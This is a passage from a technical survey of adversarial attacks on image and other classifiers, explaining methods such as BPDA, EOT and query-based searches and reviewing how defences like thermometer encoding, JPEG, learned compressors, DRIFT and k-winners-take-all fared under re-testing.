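EOT works less well when the random draws differ widely. Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) picks several image transformations from ten groups, such as JPEG compression, swirling and added noise, and applies them in a random order with random settings. Its designers tested it against BPDA and EOT together. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) re-implemented BaRT on a smaller set of images and found that BPDA approximated the gradients of its transformations badly, so the original test had overstated BaRT's robustness. The paper recommends that later defences of this kind use only differentiable transformations, so that researchers can test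 them reliably. In *DRIFT* (2025), attacks that combined BPDA and EOT reduced BaRT's accuracy to between 0% and about 11%, depending on the network and the attack.

*DRIFT* could not run the same attack on DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model, because the attack needed more memory than was available. We can infer little from this about how robust DiffPure is. As Athalye and colleagues put it, making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust.

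### When exact derivatives mislead

Even a differentiable layer can give a useless gradient. Athalye and colleagues examined a detector that flags adversarial examples from the distances between an input's internal representation and its k nearest neighbours. The distances to the current neighbours have derivatives, but following them did not lower the detector's score, because the neighbours change as the input moves. LLE also depends on nearest neighbours, so its gradients between jumps may be less helpful to an attacker than they look.

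In that case it was easier for the attacker to ignore the detector. Athalye and colleagues made images that the classifier would get wrong with high confidence. Within a budget of 0.015, these images lowered the classifier's accuracy to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of them as ordinary, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

### Layers that run an optimisation loop

Defense-GAN uses a generator G, a network that turns a short list of random numbers z into an image of a digit. To classify an image x, the system searches by gradient descent for the z whose image G(z) is closest to x, then classifies G(z) instead of x. In principle an attacker could backpropagate through every step of the search, but that means multiplying the derivatives of many steps. Over 200 steps, a gradient that shrinks by a tenth at each step falls to less than a billionth of its original size, and one that grows by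 a tenth at each step increases by a factor of almost 200 million.

Reparameterisation avoids the loop. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces only images that the layer leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). For Defense-GAN the natural choice of h is the generator itself. Athalye and colleagues searched for the z that minimises

$$\|G(z)-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(G(z))$$

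where the first term keeps the new image close to the original, and the second, weighted by c, is small when the classifier gets it wrong. The gradient passes through G once. On MNIST, every attack succeeded, with an average l2 change about 1.46 times as large as an undefended network required. Each took under a minute.

These images would defeat Defense-GAN if its search were perfect, but they did not defeat the real one. The real search moves even images that the generator made, so the condition g(h(z)) = h(z) fails. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, which reduced accuracy only to 55%. Defense-GAN was the one defence of the seven with obfuscated gradients that they only partly broke. The remaining accuracy is hard to credit to the idea behind the defence, because it depends on the search being imperfect.

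PixelDefend posed a similar obstacle, and the paper dismissed attacks through the whole system as impractical. It reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 0.031, but BPDA reduced this to 9%.

### Why the attacker never has to invert the layer

The inversion attack in the case for LLE-DNN changes g(x) first and then looks for an image that produces the changed version. BPDA and the other attacks here change the image itself and then run the layer on it. The transposed matrix in the BPDA formula only converts a direction at the output of the layer into a direction at the pixels, and does not invert g.

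An attacker doesn't need to invert a layer that averages two pixels. Nobody can recover the input (0.2, 0.6) from its average, 0.4, because other inputs have the same average, but the attacker already has the input. If the classifier's gradient indicates that a higher average would help the attack, the attacker can add 0.05 to both pixels, which gives (0.25, 0.65) and raises the average to 0.45.

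A layer that discards information can still make attacks fail, if no perturbation within the budget changes g(x) enough to change the class. There would then be no adversarial examples to find, so the system would stay robust even if someone found a way to invert the layer approximately.

### Attacking a copy

An attacker who has no gradient for the defended system can compute one for a copy. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested nine defences with two versions of this transfer attack. The "pure" attacker trains an ordinary network on the original training data and never queries the defended system. The "adaptive" attacker uses the defended system to label the training images and further images, then trains the copy on those labels, so that the copy learns the combined behaviour of the layer and the classifier. In both versions, the attacker then runs six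 white-box attacks on the copy and submits the resulting images to the defended system.

Mahmood and colleagues scored each defence by how many percentage points of accuracy it gained over an undefended network under the same attack. On both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 points against the adaptive attacker. A modified JPEG compression gained 13.8 points on CIFAR-10 when the attacker had all the training data, but its gain was around zero or negative when the attacker had only part of it. The k-winners-take-all defence, which replaces the network's activation functions with discontinuous ones, performed about the same as the undefended network or slightly worse.

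Buffer Zones had the largest gain on CIFAR-10, 66.7 points, but lost 17 points of clean accuracy. It gives several classifiers different secret transformations and rejects the input if the classifiers disagree. Another defence that rejects suspicious inputs gained 31.9 points on CIFAR-10. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that rejection helps because the attacker cannot use a rejected image to train the copy. BaRT did well on Fashion-MNIST but reached only about 48% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so there was little accuracy to protect. Mahmood and colleagues did not test attacks that rely on queries alone, arguing that even a little random noise weakens them.

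Transfer attacks have become much stronger since then. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred of them. They tested most of the attacks by making adversarial examples on one ordinary network, ResNet-50, and trying them on 12 other systems. The basic iterated attack fooled those systems 22% of the time on average, and the best attack 90%. The best attack computes its gradients over many random transformations of the image and slight variations of the attacker's own network, which stops it from exploiting quirks that only that network has.

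Three of the 12 systems clean the image with a denoising or generative model before classifying it. The best attack made them misclassify between 89% and 98% of images, although the attacker had no model of the cleaning step. But the attack was allowed perturbations of up to 16/255, four times the common limit for ImageNet. An adversarially trained network had an error rate of 60.9% under the best attack and 39.7% under the basic one. Both rates include images that the network gets wrong without any attack, so they overstate the attacks' effect.

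A copy works best if it resembles the target. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, attacked a highly robust ImageNet network with BASES, a method that combines several copies and adjusts the weight given to each after every query. The attack succeeded on 1.26% of images when the copies were all ordinary networks, and on 12.55% when they also included robust networks.

### Searching with confidence scores

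The pixel-by-pixel estimate of the gradient from confidence scores is called finite differences. With two queries for each pixel i, one with the pixel raised by a small amount h and one with it lowered, the formula is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x+h e_i)-L(x-h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here e_i is a change of 1 in pixel i alone. The choice of h matters if the layer rounds. In the two-pixel example, h = 0.01 never crosses a rounding boundary, so the estimate is (0, 0). With h = 0.05 the estimate is (1, −1), the same as the straight-through gradient, and the attacker can get it without knowing anything about the layer. But estimating a single gradient for a CIFAR-10 image takes 6,144 queries.

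Random search avoids estimating gradients. The attacker tracks the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. At each step, the attacker proposes a random change within the budget, queries the system, and keeps the change if the margin falls. The attack succeeds once the margin is negative. Square Attack (Andriushchenko et al., 2020) uses square-shaped changes. These suit convolutional networks, which respond to local patterns, and are large enough to push many pixels over a rounding boundary.

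In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) tested Square Attack on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, with 2,500 queries per image and a perturbation budget of 0.05, about three times the usual. They also tested two defences, random input noise and AAA. AAA leaves the image unchanged but distorts the reported scores so that a falling margin often looks like a rising one.

| Network | No defence | Input noise, 0.01 | Input noise, 0.02 | AAA, ordinary attack | AAA, adapted attack |
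|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 1.6% | 46.4% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 22.2% |
| RegNet-Y | 3.1% | 49.8% | 53.8% | 79.9% | 17.5% |
| MaxViT-T | 15.1% | 71.3% | 73.0% | 91.9% | 40.6% |

The adapted attack modifies the search only slightly. When the margin stops falling, the attacker starts accepting changes that appear to raise it, and switches back if progress stalls again. The version of AAA in the table loses more than half its accuracy to this attack.

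Noise seriously hinders the search because the attacker can no longer tell a slightly better image from one that scored well by chance. None of the adapted searches that Fu and colleagues tried did much better against it. But none of them averaged repeated queries of the same image, the obvious way to reduce noise, and a limit of 2,500 queries would allow little averaging. A white-box attacker has no such limit and can compute gradients through added noise.

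Fu and colleagues propose their own defence, which makes the reported margin jump up and down so that neither direction of search is reliable. The attack that reduced its accuracy most was a search that sometimes accepts worse images to escape dead ends. This search left the three defended networks at 60.9%, 66.3% and 81.4% accuracy, and the undefended networks at 58.1%, 61.5% and 78.0%. Because the attack is weak even against undefended networks, the result does not show how the defence would fare against a good one.

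### Searching with labels alone

Decision-based attacks need only the predicted class, so a missing gradient makes no difference to them. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced one called the Boundary Attack. Unlike PGD, it starts from an image that the system already gets wrong, such as one with a very large change, and moves it towards the original in small random steps, keeping only those that leave the label wrong.

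HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2020), takes more deliberate steps. It first uses binary search to find a point on the line between the two images where the label changes. From that point x′ it tries B small random changes u_b of size δ and combines them into a direction:

$$v = \frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x'+\delta u_b)\,u_b$$

where φ is 1 if the system gets the image wrong and −1 if it gets it right. The average v points towards the region where the system errs. The attacker moves in that direction, searches again on the line back to the original, and repeats until the change fits the budget.

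Binary search alone solves the rounding example. The attacker starts from (0.32, 0.67), which the system misclassifies, and moves halfway towards the original (0.52, 0.47). The midpoint, (0.42, 0.57), is still misclassified, and so is the next one, (0.47, 0.52). The third, (0.495, 0.495), is a tie, so the attacker goes back half a step to (0.4825, 0.5075), which is misclassified. After four queries the change is 0.0375 per pixel, smaller than the step of 0.05 that BPDA took.

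On real images, label-only attacks are much slower than score-based ones because each answer carries little information. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), the strongest score-based attacks can succeed with dozens of queries, while label-only attacks need thousands. A service that limits queries can therefore stop many of them. A randomised layer also hinders them, because one misleading label can send a binary search to the wrong half of the line. Distorting the scores has no effect on label-only attacks, and Fu and colleagues say that their defence neither helps nor harms against them.

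Attackers can save queries by starting from a copy of the system. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks. The best query attacks used gradients from a copy to choose which changes to try on the real system, both when it returned scores and when it returned only labels.

### How much weaker are attacks without gradients?

Against an undefended network, black-box attacks are hardly weaker than attacks that use the network's gradients. At the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, the best three of the 13 black-box attacks that Djilani and colleagues tested succeeded on between 81% and 90% of images. Against an adversarially trained network of the same architecture, the best of the 13, Square Attack, succeeded on 16%, while AutoAttack, which also uses gradients, succeeded on 44%.

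Adversarial training leaves useful gradients in place, and an attacker who can use them does much better than one who cannot. So an attack with BPDA may still succeed against a new hardening layer even if Square Attack fails. Knowing the layer also helps the attacker. Djilani and colleagues cite earlier work in which a preprocessing step unknown to the attacker made query attacks seven times less effective, but attacks designed around the same step easily overcame it.

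## Do layers that round, recode or compress the input hold up?

Many hardening layers for images are ordinary operations that round or recode the brightness values, compress the picture or redraw it. Their designers usually measured good robustness, but it fell, often to zero, when attackers used BPDA, averaged over the layer's randomness with EOT, or ran the attack for longer.

### Thermometer encoding

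Buckman, Roy and colleagues proposed thermometer encoding in 2018. They were responding to the idea that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. The layer replaces each pixel value x with a row of l digits, and digit k records whether x is above the threshold k/l:

$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x > k/l\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it is above the thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6. The value 0.69 gets the same code, and 0.71 gets 1111111000. A CIFAR-10 image of 3,072 values turns into 30,720 digits, and the defender trains the network on those.

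The code breaks the linearity by giving the network a separate weight for every threshold. If the sixth digit has a weight of 5, the seventh a weight of −5 and the others zero, the pixel contributes 5 when its value is between 0.6 and 0.7 and nothing when it is darker or brighter, which a single weight on the brightness cannot do. Like rounding, the code also has no useful derivative.

For BPDA, Athalye and colleagues used a ramp as the stand-in for each digit:

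$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\,0),\,1)$$

For a pixel value of 0.66, the ramps give 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and then four zeros. Rounding them up to whole numbers restores the code (the paper mistakenly says down). The first six ramps have a slope of 1 and the last four a slope of 0, so the attacker's gradient for this pixel is the sum of the network's gradients at the first six digits. This approximates the layer only crudely, because lowering the pixel slightly would switch off only the sixth digit, and raising it slightly would switch on the seventh, which the stand-in treats as fixed.

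Thermometer encoding alone kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 when its designers tested it with their own attack, which searches over the codes. BPDA reduced accuracy to 0% at that budget and to 1% at about half of it, so a network with the layer did no better than an ordinary one.

The designers also combined the layer with adversarial training, using seven steps of their own attack to make the training examples, and reported 80% accuracy under that attack. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure with the same attack, but accuracy fell to 30% when they used BPDA. Adversarial training without the layer keeps about 50%, so adding the layer made it worse. The attack used in training was probably too weak, which was also the problem with training on FGSM examples.

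The designers' white-box attack left the thermometer network with 80% accuracy, but adversarial examples they transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network left it with 67%. This was a warning sign, because an attacker who knows more about the network should do at least as well as one who knows less. The better-informed attacker also did worse in the tests of LLE-DNN.

### Rounding, JPEG and redrawn pictures

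Chuan Guo, Rana and colleagues tested five transformations on ImageNet in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2018). One was random cropping and rescaling. The other four change the pixel values themselves:

- Bit-depth reduction rounds each value to fewer levels. Going from 8 bits to 3 leaves 8 levels instead of 256.
- JPEG compression divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, converts each block to a list of frequencies, and rounds every frequency to a multiple of a fixed step. Fine detail gets the largest steps, so most of it disappears.
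- Total variance minimisation drops pixels at random and fills the gaps with the smoothest picture that still agrees with the pixels it kept.
- Image quilting replaces every small patch with a similar patch from a stock of clean images, and hides the seams by cutting along the path where neighbouring patches differ least.

All four can erase a small perturbation. Suppose JPEG rounds a frequency's value to the nearest multiple of 16, so that 34 becomes 32. If the attacker raises the 34 to 37, it still rounds to 32 and the change is erased. If the attacker raises it to 41, it rounds to 48, and a change of 7 becomes a change of 16. Rounding therefore removes some of the attacker's changes and magnifies others, and BPDA helps the attacker find the useful ones.

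Total variance minimisation can be written as a small optimisation problem. If K is the set of pixels that the layer kept, it looks for the picture z that minimises

$$\sum_{i\in K}(z_i-x_i)^2 + \lambda\sum_{i,j\ \text{neighbours}}|z_i-z_j|$$

where λ sets how much smoothness counts. In a row of three pixels, 0.50, 0.53 and 0.50, dropping the middle one gives 0.50 throughout, and an attacker's change of 0.03 has gone. Which pixels the layer drops is random, so the attacker cannot plan around a particular choice.

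Quilting replaces the most of the input, since every pixel in its output comes from a clean image. But the attacker still influences which clean patches the layer chooses, because a small change to the input can make a different patch the nearest match and so change the image the classifier receives.

The strongest of these defences kept over 60% accuracy in the original tests. Chuan Guo's group had not managed a successful white-box attack, and called the attacker's ignorance of the random choices "particularly crucial". Athalye and colleagues then adapted their attack to each layer. They used BPDA for bit-depth reduction and JPEG, with the identity function as the stand-in for the layer, and EOT for cropping. Total variance minimisation and quilting are both random and non-differentiable, so attacking them required both methods. Accuracy under the strongest defence fell to 0%, and the attack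 made the classifier output a specific wrong class, chosen at random for each image, every time.

The size of the change allowed in this result is uncertain by a factor of ten. The original group limited the change to 0.01 of the image's length as a vector. The text of the re-test gives this as a root-mean-square change of 0.05 per pixel value, but its results table lists 0.005. The smaller figure fits better, because pixel values are typically around 0.5, and 1% of that is 0.005. If it is correct, an average change of little more than one brightness step out of 255 was enough to defeat all of these layers.

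JPEG has also failed in further re-tests. Shin and Song had already bypassed it in 2017 by building a differentiable version. In *DRIFT*, an adaptive attack at 4/255 reduced accuracy with JPEG to 0% on all four ImageNet networks tested. The same attack also defeated BaRT's random transformations.

### A hidden layer, and a bug in a test

Rakin, He and colleagues proposed blind pre-processing in 2018. It passes the input through a set of non-linear functions, which they assumed the attacker would not know. They reported that it raised accuracy on MNIST under a "white-box" attack from 94.3% to 98.7%. That attacker knew the network but not the pre-processing, so the figure does not apply to a white-box attacker in the usual sense, who would know the functions and could use BPDA to attack through them. No outside group appears to have published a re-test.

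Diallo and Patras (2024) made a stronger claim for *Sabre*, which they intended to withstand attackers with complete knowledge of the model. It combines an adaptive filter on the input's frequencies with a reconstruction of the input. They presented the work at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference.

Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found clear signs of gradient masking in Sabre's published evaluation and traced them to a bug in its code. Correcting one line in the original repository reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%. Diallo and Patras then modified the defence and added a component that their paper had not described. This version had a second bug, and changing one more line made it do worse on MNIST than binarisation, which rounds every pixel to black or white. Binarisation is a hard baseline to beat on MNIST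 because the digits are already nearly black and white, but it is also one of the simplest hardening layers.

Two more versions of the code followed, and Carlini defeated each by changing a single line. Carlini posted the first version of the critique on 6 May 2024 and the third on 1 July.

Thermometer encoding's designers tested it with an attack that was too weak for the layer, while Sabre's original evaluation code did not work as intended. Either mistake produces a high figure for robust accuracy, and a reader of the paper alone would have trouble telling which one had occurred. Carlini could find the error in Sabre's evaluation because the code was public, unlike the code for many older defences.

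### Learned compressors

JPEG often leaves visible blocks and smears, which can confuse a classifier even without an attack. Newer compressors are neural networks that learn to encode and decode pictures. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested several of them as defensive layers on ImageNet to see whether how natural the decoded pictures look affects robustness.

The training loss for such a compressor has up to three parts:

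$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{rate} + \lambda D - \beta R$$

The first is the number of bits that the compressed file needs. D, the distortion, is the distance between a picture and its reconstruction. R, the realism, is high when the reconstructions as a group have the same statistics as natural images. A compressor with β = 0 minimises distortion and tends to blur whatever it cannot store. With a larger β, it adds plausible detail instead. For example, if the texture of some leaves does not fit in the file, the decoder generates leaf-like texture. Räber and colleagues suggest that this could help because the classifier gets pictures of the kind it trained on, and because the generated detail may cover up the attacker's changes.

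They ran several attacks on each compressor. One ignored the compressor and attacked the bare classifier. Another backpropagated through the compressor itself, or through a smoothed version in the case of JPEG. Two used BPDA, first with the identity as the stand-in and then with a second neural network that they had trained to imitate the compressor. The accuracies below are for a ResNet-50 classifier at a budget of 4/255:

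| Compressor | No attack | Attack on the bare classifier | Compressor's own gradients | BPDA, identity | BPDA, trained imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior (low realism) | 78.7% | 48.8% | 78.8% | 10.9% | 1.0% |
| HiFiC (high realism) | 61.5% | 59.5% | 11.8% | 44.7% | 24.0% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 44.9% | 16.3% | 39.4% | 29.0% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 59.8% | 35.9% | 56.4% | 47.6% |
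| ELIC (low realism) | 60.0% | 58.8% | 16.4% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| JPEG | 70.3% | 65.7% | 8.7% | 18.7% | 5.2% |

Hyperprior is an extreme case of gradient masking. PGD through it leaves accuracy unchanged, even after 400 steps, and the attack did about equally well when the group replaced Hyperprior's gradients with random numbers. BPDA with the trained imitation reduced accuracy to 1%. Without that test, Hyperprior would have looked like a nearly perfect defence with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

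The table also shows that no single attack is enough. The trained imitation was the best attack on hyperprior and JPEG, but against high-realism CRDR it was much weaker than an attack using the compressor's own gradients. Someone who tried only BPDA would have credited CRDR with about 48%.

High realism did make CRDR harder to attack. A further attack, which takes its gradients from the same compressor at a different realism setting, lowered the 35.9% only to 34.5%. MRIC, another compressor with an adjustable setting, kept 39.0% at high realism and 26.7% at low. However, most of these attacks ran for only ten steps, and CRDR's accuracy keeps falling when PGD runs for longer. In a test on 5,000 images, high-realism CRDR had these accuracies:

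| PGD steps | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.1% | 24.4% |
| 50 | 23.3% | 10.9% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 8.9% |
| 400 | 19.2% | 6.5% |

After 400 steps, the low-realism setting kept 7.7% accuracy at the smaller budget and 1.5% at the larger one. Realism still helps, although part of the difference comes from clean accuracy, which is 16 points higher at the high-realism setting. At the smaller budget, the high-realism setting keeps 31% of its clean accuracy and the low-realism setting keeps 17%.

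Realism cannot be the whole explanation, because HiFiC also aims for it but kept less accuracy than the low-realism versions of CRDR and MRIC. The clearest evidence that realism helps comes from comparisons within a single compressor, where raising β steadily improves robust accuracy while the rest of the design stays the same.

Räber and colleagues argue that the remaining robustness is genuine. Their evidence is that a large enough attack budget brings CRDR's accuracy close to zero, which did not happen when the attack used hyperprior's own gradients. They also plotted the loss around attacked images and found the surface about equally rough at both realism settings, so realism did not seem to add gradient masking. But at either setting the surface was around six times as rough as for the bare classifier, and they accept that CRDR masks gradients to some extent. The 19.2% could well fall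 further under an attack that smooths the surface.

An earlier paper from the same group had recommended compressing a picture repeatedly to strengthen such a layer. The group re-tested this with JPEG at a budget of 8/255. With 50 rounds of compression, accuracy was 67.9% when the attacker backpropagated through all 50, but only 7.1% when the attacker used the gradient of a single round. A defence with only one round had 5.5% accuracy. The extra rounds made the gradient less useful to the attacker but did little to make the model more robust. The result also shows that the most faithful attack is not necessarily the strongest.

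The study left out compressors built on diffusion models, which produce the most realistic pictures, because attacking them takes too much computation. As a partial check, the researchers attacked a diffusion model that cleans images without compressing them. With a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps, the attack reduced accuracy to roughly 20%, compared with 8.9% for CRDR. The test covered only 64 images and took two days on two large GPUs.

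### DRIFT and its random filters

*DRIFT* draws a different lesson from the failures of JPEG and BaRT. It argues that EOT works against a random layer because the gradients through the layer's different random versions point in largely the same direction, so their average is a good direction for the attack. The proposed defence is fully differentiable and is designed to make those gradients point in different directions.

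It places four small convolutional filters in front of a fixed classifier and picks one at random for each input. Each filter adds a learned correction to the image, so the picture stays recognisable. For two filters with gradients g₁ and g₂, the paper measures their agreement by the squared cosine of the angle between them:

$$\Gamma = \left(\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|}\right)^2$$

The value is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For example, it is 0.36 for the gradients (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Two of the four terms in the training loss penalize this kind of alignment. The other two encourage correct answers on clean images and on adversarial examples made for the bare classifier.

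With four filters, perpendicular gradients only halve the force of an attack, to a first approximation. Suppose all four gradients have length 1 and are exactly perpendicular, which gives Γ its best possible value. A small step along one filter's gradient raises that filter's loss at a rate of 1 and leaves the other losses unchanged. A step of the same length along the average of the four gradients raises all four losses at once, each at a rate of 0.5. This is consistent with the paper's theorem, which covers only perturbations that an attacker makes on a single filter.

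DRIFT nevertheless reports high robustness. On ViT-B/16, an image network with 80.5% clean accuracy, it kept 64.2% at a budget of 4/255 against PGD with BPDA and EOT. EOT with the filters' true gradients was more effective and left 56.7%, as expected, because the filters are differentiable and replacing them with the identity only discards information. Without the two terms that push the filters' gradients apart, accuracy under the same EOT attack was 8.5%, so nearly all of the measured robustness depends on making those gradients disagree.

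DRIFT did not face as strong an attack as JPEG had. Both attacks averaged five draws per step. JPEG is not random, so five draws give the same gradient five times and nothing is missing. For DRIFT, if each draw picks one of the four filters with equal probability, five draws include all of them only 23% of the time. The attacker is usually working without at least one filter. The paper's own appendix shows how much this matters on ViT-B/16:

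| Budget | 5 draws per step | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 82.0% | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| 2/255 | 74.6% | 64.5% | 60.8% |
| 4/255 | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% |

At the two larger budgets, accuracy still fell by about six points between 10 and 20 draws. With only four filters, an attacker can compute all four gradients and take the exact average instead of sampling. *DRIFT* does not report that attack, and there appears to be no independent re-test.

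The paper checks for gradient masking in two ways. First, it compares the computed gradients with slopes measured by making small changes to the input, and they agree well. This confirms that the gradients are correct at a point, but not that following them leads to the worst perturbation. Second, it plots the loss around an image, and the plot looks smooth. However, the plot covers two random directions and extends an l2 distance of only about 0.012 along each. An attack with a budget of 4/255 can move an image of 224 by 224 pixels about 500 times as far.

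Some of the baseline figures are also odd. With JPEG at its stronger setting, one network classified 45.0% of images correctly without an attack and 65.6% under one. An attack should not raise accuracy by 20 points. Most of the JPEG and BaRT results are multiples of 1/189, which suggests a test set of 189 images. With so few images, chance alone could move a figure by several points.

### Rounding outside photographs

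Rounding has spread to other kinds of data. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025), in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense*, applied it to a detector that classifies Windows programs from 2,381 numerical features. The detector first estimates how uncertain it is about a program, by running the network ten times with some units randomly switched off and measuring how much the answers vary. It then rounds the features to b bits:

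$$Q_b(x) = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{x}{2^{8-b}}\right)\cdot 2^{8-b}$$

The system keeps 8 bits of each feature for programs it classifies with high confidence, 6 bits for uncertain ones, and 4 bits for the most uncertain. At 4 bits, a feature value of 100 becomes 96. For uncertain programs, the system also uses a second classifier based on simpler features such as byte counts.

Clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 91.4% to 91.0%. The average success rate across the main set of attacks fell from 72.3% to 34.4%. The designers also tried an attack that combined BPDA with EOT, averaging over ten draws of the randomly disabled units, which succeeded 31.5% of the time. They call this their strongest adaptive attempt and take the result as a sign of genuine robustness.

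The adaptive attack's poor result looks more like a sign of a weak attack than of a strong defence. The Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard optimisation-based method, succeeded 37.2% of the time and ordinary PGD 35.2%, and an attack built around the defence should succeed more often than either. The adaptive attack was limited to 50 queries, while the random search in the same table had 5,000. The paper also gives no success rate for the adaptive attack against the undefended detector, so nobody can tell how much of its failure is due to the layer. Adversarial training did better than the paper's own system, with an average attack success rate of 28.6%. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi prefer their system because it needs less computation to run, but their comparison assigns adversarial training ten times the computation per file, when its extra computation normally occurs during training.

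Chen, He and colleagues (2026) report more informative tests in *QCLR*. Their networks recognise human actions from skeleton data, the three-dimensional positions of a person's joints over time. One layer rounds each coordinate to the nearest 0.1. A second, deeper in the network, replaces each list of features with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. All the gradient attacks used BPDA with a straight-through estimator, and the researchers counted successes only among examples the network had originally classified correctly.

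For one network on NTU-60, a dataset with 60 kinds of action, the attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Layers | PGD | SMART, an attack made for skeletons | APGD-DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.98% | 100% | 99.42% |
| Rounded coordinates | 84.46% | 100% | 59.93% |
| Codebook | 5.94% | 3.28% | 100% |
| Both | 5.99% | 4.13% | 54.86% |

APGD-DLR is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses a different loss. This loss is based on ratios of differences between class scores, so it doesn't flatten when the network is very confident. APGD-DLR had a perturbation budget of 0.005, half of PGD's, and ran for a third as many steps.

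In the codebook row, the codebook appears to stop 94% of attacks when tested with PGD, but it stops none when tested with APGD-DLR. Yet adding this codebook to the rounded coordinates lowers SMART's success rate from 100% to 4%. The codebook must be blocking SMART's search for adversarial examples, since a better attack can still find them easily. Chen and colleagues conclude instead that the two layers have complementary strengths.

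The rounding itself may help. APGD-DLR succeeded 89% of the time with a rounding step of 0.01, but only 55% to 60% of the time with a step of 0.1, depending on whether the codebook was present. With both layers, a black-box attack that runs until it succeeds had to move the joints about four times as far. Either result could be due to the search being harder, and an attack with more iterations or a better stand-in would help test this.

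### Which gains remain

The table shows the first figure for each layer next to the lowest later figure. For the skeleton data, the figures are the share of attacks that failed.

| Design | Dataset | Budget | First figure | Later figure | Source of the later figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 50% | 0% | Outside group |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 80% | 30% | Outside group |
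| Best of the transformations by Chuan Guo's group | ImageNet | 0.01, relative l2 | Over 60% | 0% | Outside group |
| Hyperprior compression | ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 1.0% | Same paper |
| CRDR compression, high realism | ImageNet | 4/255 | 36.1% | 19.2% | Same paper |
| DRIFT on ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 4/255 | 64.2% | 38.6% | Same paper |
| QCLR, codebook only | NTU-60 | 0.01, then 0.005 | 94% | 0% | Same paper |
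| QCLR, both layers | NTU-60 | 0.01, then 0.005 | 94% | 45% | Same paper |

The malware detector has no later figure. Of the layers here, only CRDR, DRIFT and the full version of QCLR still show a substantial gain. The later figures for all three come from their designers or from the paper that proposed the explanation, and outside attackers have not yet tested them.

Even if these gains are real, they are smaller than those of robust training. Räber and colleagues tested eleven of the best ImageNet models from RobustBench, whose accuracy under PGD at 4/255 ranged from 58.0% to 70.7%. Putting high-realism CRDR in front of them lowered each model's accuracy under attack by 3.9 to 6.0 points and its clean accuracy by 1.4 to 2.7 points. Athalye and colleagues had already found that PixelDefend, which also redraws the image before classifying it, added nothing to adversarial training. Compression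 may remove details that robust networks have learned to rely on, or these networks may have adapted so closely to clean images and the kind of noise PGD produces that any other change hurts them. No experiment has yet separated the two explanations.

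## Do discontinuous activations and trained front ends hold up?

A defence can also block gradients inside the network, for example with units that switch on and off abruptly. Other systems are smooth but still give PGD useless gradients because of how their designers trained or combined the parts. Most of the robustness reported for both kinds of defence disappeared when attackers measured slopes over a wider area or took gradients from a simpler version of the system.

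### k-winners-take-all

Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, proposed replacing it with k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), which keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero:

$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values of } y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

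Suppose a layer has five units with the values (0.90, 0.50, 0.49, 0.10, −0.30) and k = 2. The function keeps the two largest values and outputs (0.90, 0.50, 0, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 0.51, the output becomes (0.90, 0, 0.51, 0, 0). If the next layer gives the second unit a weight of 2 and the third a weight of −2, their joint contribution jumps from 1.00 to −1.02. With ReLU, it would have moved only from 0.02 to −0.02.

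Between such switches, the network is a linear function of the image. In a ReLU network the linear pieces join at their edges, but in a k-WTA network they are disconnected, and a gradient describes only the piece that the image is on. Xiao and colleagues proved that these pieces become very small in wide layers. They considered a layer with random weights, m inputs and l units, of which k-WTA keeps a share γ. Ignoring changes that merely scale the whole input up or down, let β be the squared size of a change divided by the squared length of the input. If

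$$l \ge \Omega\!\left(\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}\,\log\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}\right)$$

then, with high probability, every change of at least that size switches the set of active units. The Ω means that the formula holds up to a constant factor, so it gives the rate at which the required width grows, but not how wide a real layer has to be.

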